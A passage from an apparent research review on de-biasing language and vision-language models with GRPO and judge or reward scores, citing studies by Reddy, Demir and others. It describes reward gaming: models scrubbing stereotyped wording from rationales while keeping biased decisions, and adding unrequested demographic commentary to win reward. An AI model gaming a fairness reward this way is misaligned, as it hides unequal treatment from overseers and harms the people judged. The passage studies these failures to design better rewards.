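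The evidence about decisions is thin, however. Reddy and colleagues tested only the ambiguous questions in BBQ, where abstaining is always correct, and some of the sentences used to train the scorer came from BBQ. The scorer's rank correlation with an outside measure of attacks on identity groups was better than that of the five alternatives they tried, but it was only 0.47, low enough that a model could still improve its score considerably without becoming less biased.

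### Learning what the judge accepts

A judge's score can train a model only on differences the judge can detect. A judge that read the rationales for Tamika Williams's and Todd Baker's matching résumés separately could give both a perfect score, and training on those scores would not push the model to change either decision. If a rationale contained a stereotype, deleting the sentence containing it would earn as much reward as making the decision without the stereotype, and would probably be easier to learn.

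The training algorithm can make this worse. Reddy and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from each one's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 for fairness, the last one gets the same advantage as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. A slight preference for certain wording can therefore become a strong training signal. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025), another text-only study, warns that a poorly specified reward can produce superficial improvements.

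There is little direct evidence of models removing biased wording from their rationales while making the same biased decisions, but a related experiment shows how training on a reward can produce unwanted wording. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-only Qwen3-4B model on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, using a reward model that scored helpfulness, not bias. Ordinary GRPO made the responses more helpful but widened the differences between groups, including in yes-or-no decisions.

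The reward model was part of the cause. When Demir and colleagues gave it an identical response under both prompts, it usually scored the response higher under the white or male prompt. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so a constant preference of this kind cancels out. But the reward model also scored responses higher under the prompt that had produced them than under the other prompt, so training favored answers tailored to each group.

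One attempted fix averaged each response's rewards under the two prompts. The resulting model used fewer stereotypes but added paragraphs of unrequested commentary about demographics. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts. Averaging also does not penalise unequal treatment, since a response with rewards of 10 and 2 scores higher than one with 5 and 5.

### Rewarding equal treatment across pairs

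The best reply to this objection is to reward equal results on paired inputs, whatever the wording. Demir and colleagues' most successful method does this with reward scores. It takes the answers written for a man, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. If the men's answers average 9 and the women's 8, training pushes the averages together. Because both sets are scored under the same prompt, the reward model's tendency to score one prompt higher than the other cancels out.

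Three judge models gave this method the highest fairness ratings, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The trained model still added some unrequested commentary, and none of the methods fully prevented bias from growing during training. Results also depended on the type of question. A method that forced the model to predict similar next words for both prompts did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but much worse on open-ended ones.

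A reward model can give two responses the same score even when they advise men and women differently. For example, it might give 8 out of 10 both to a response that tells a man to negotiate his salary and to one that tells a woman to accept the offer politely. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) has a similar weakness. It rewards a text-only Llama model for giving male and female users answers with similar information content, measured by entropy, but two answers can have the same entropy and recommend different jobs.

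When a task ends in a decision, such as whether to accept an applicant, a developer can directly compare the model's decisions on pairs of inputs that differ only in the applicant's gender. The reward could be 1 for a correct decision, minus a penalty if the two decisions differ. Correctness has to be rewarded because a model that rejects everyone is perfectly consistent. For a VLM, the pairs could be photographs edited to change features related to race or gender but nothing relevant to the decision, such as a uniform. A model can't earn this reward by rewording its rationale, but it could learn to be consistent only on the kinds of pairs used in training, so the final test needs different kinds.
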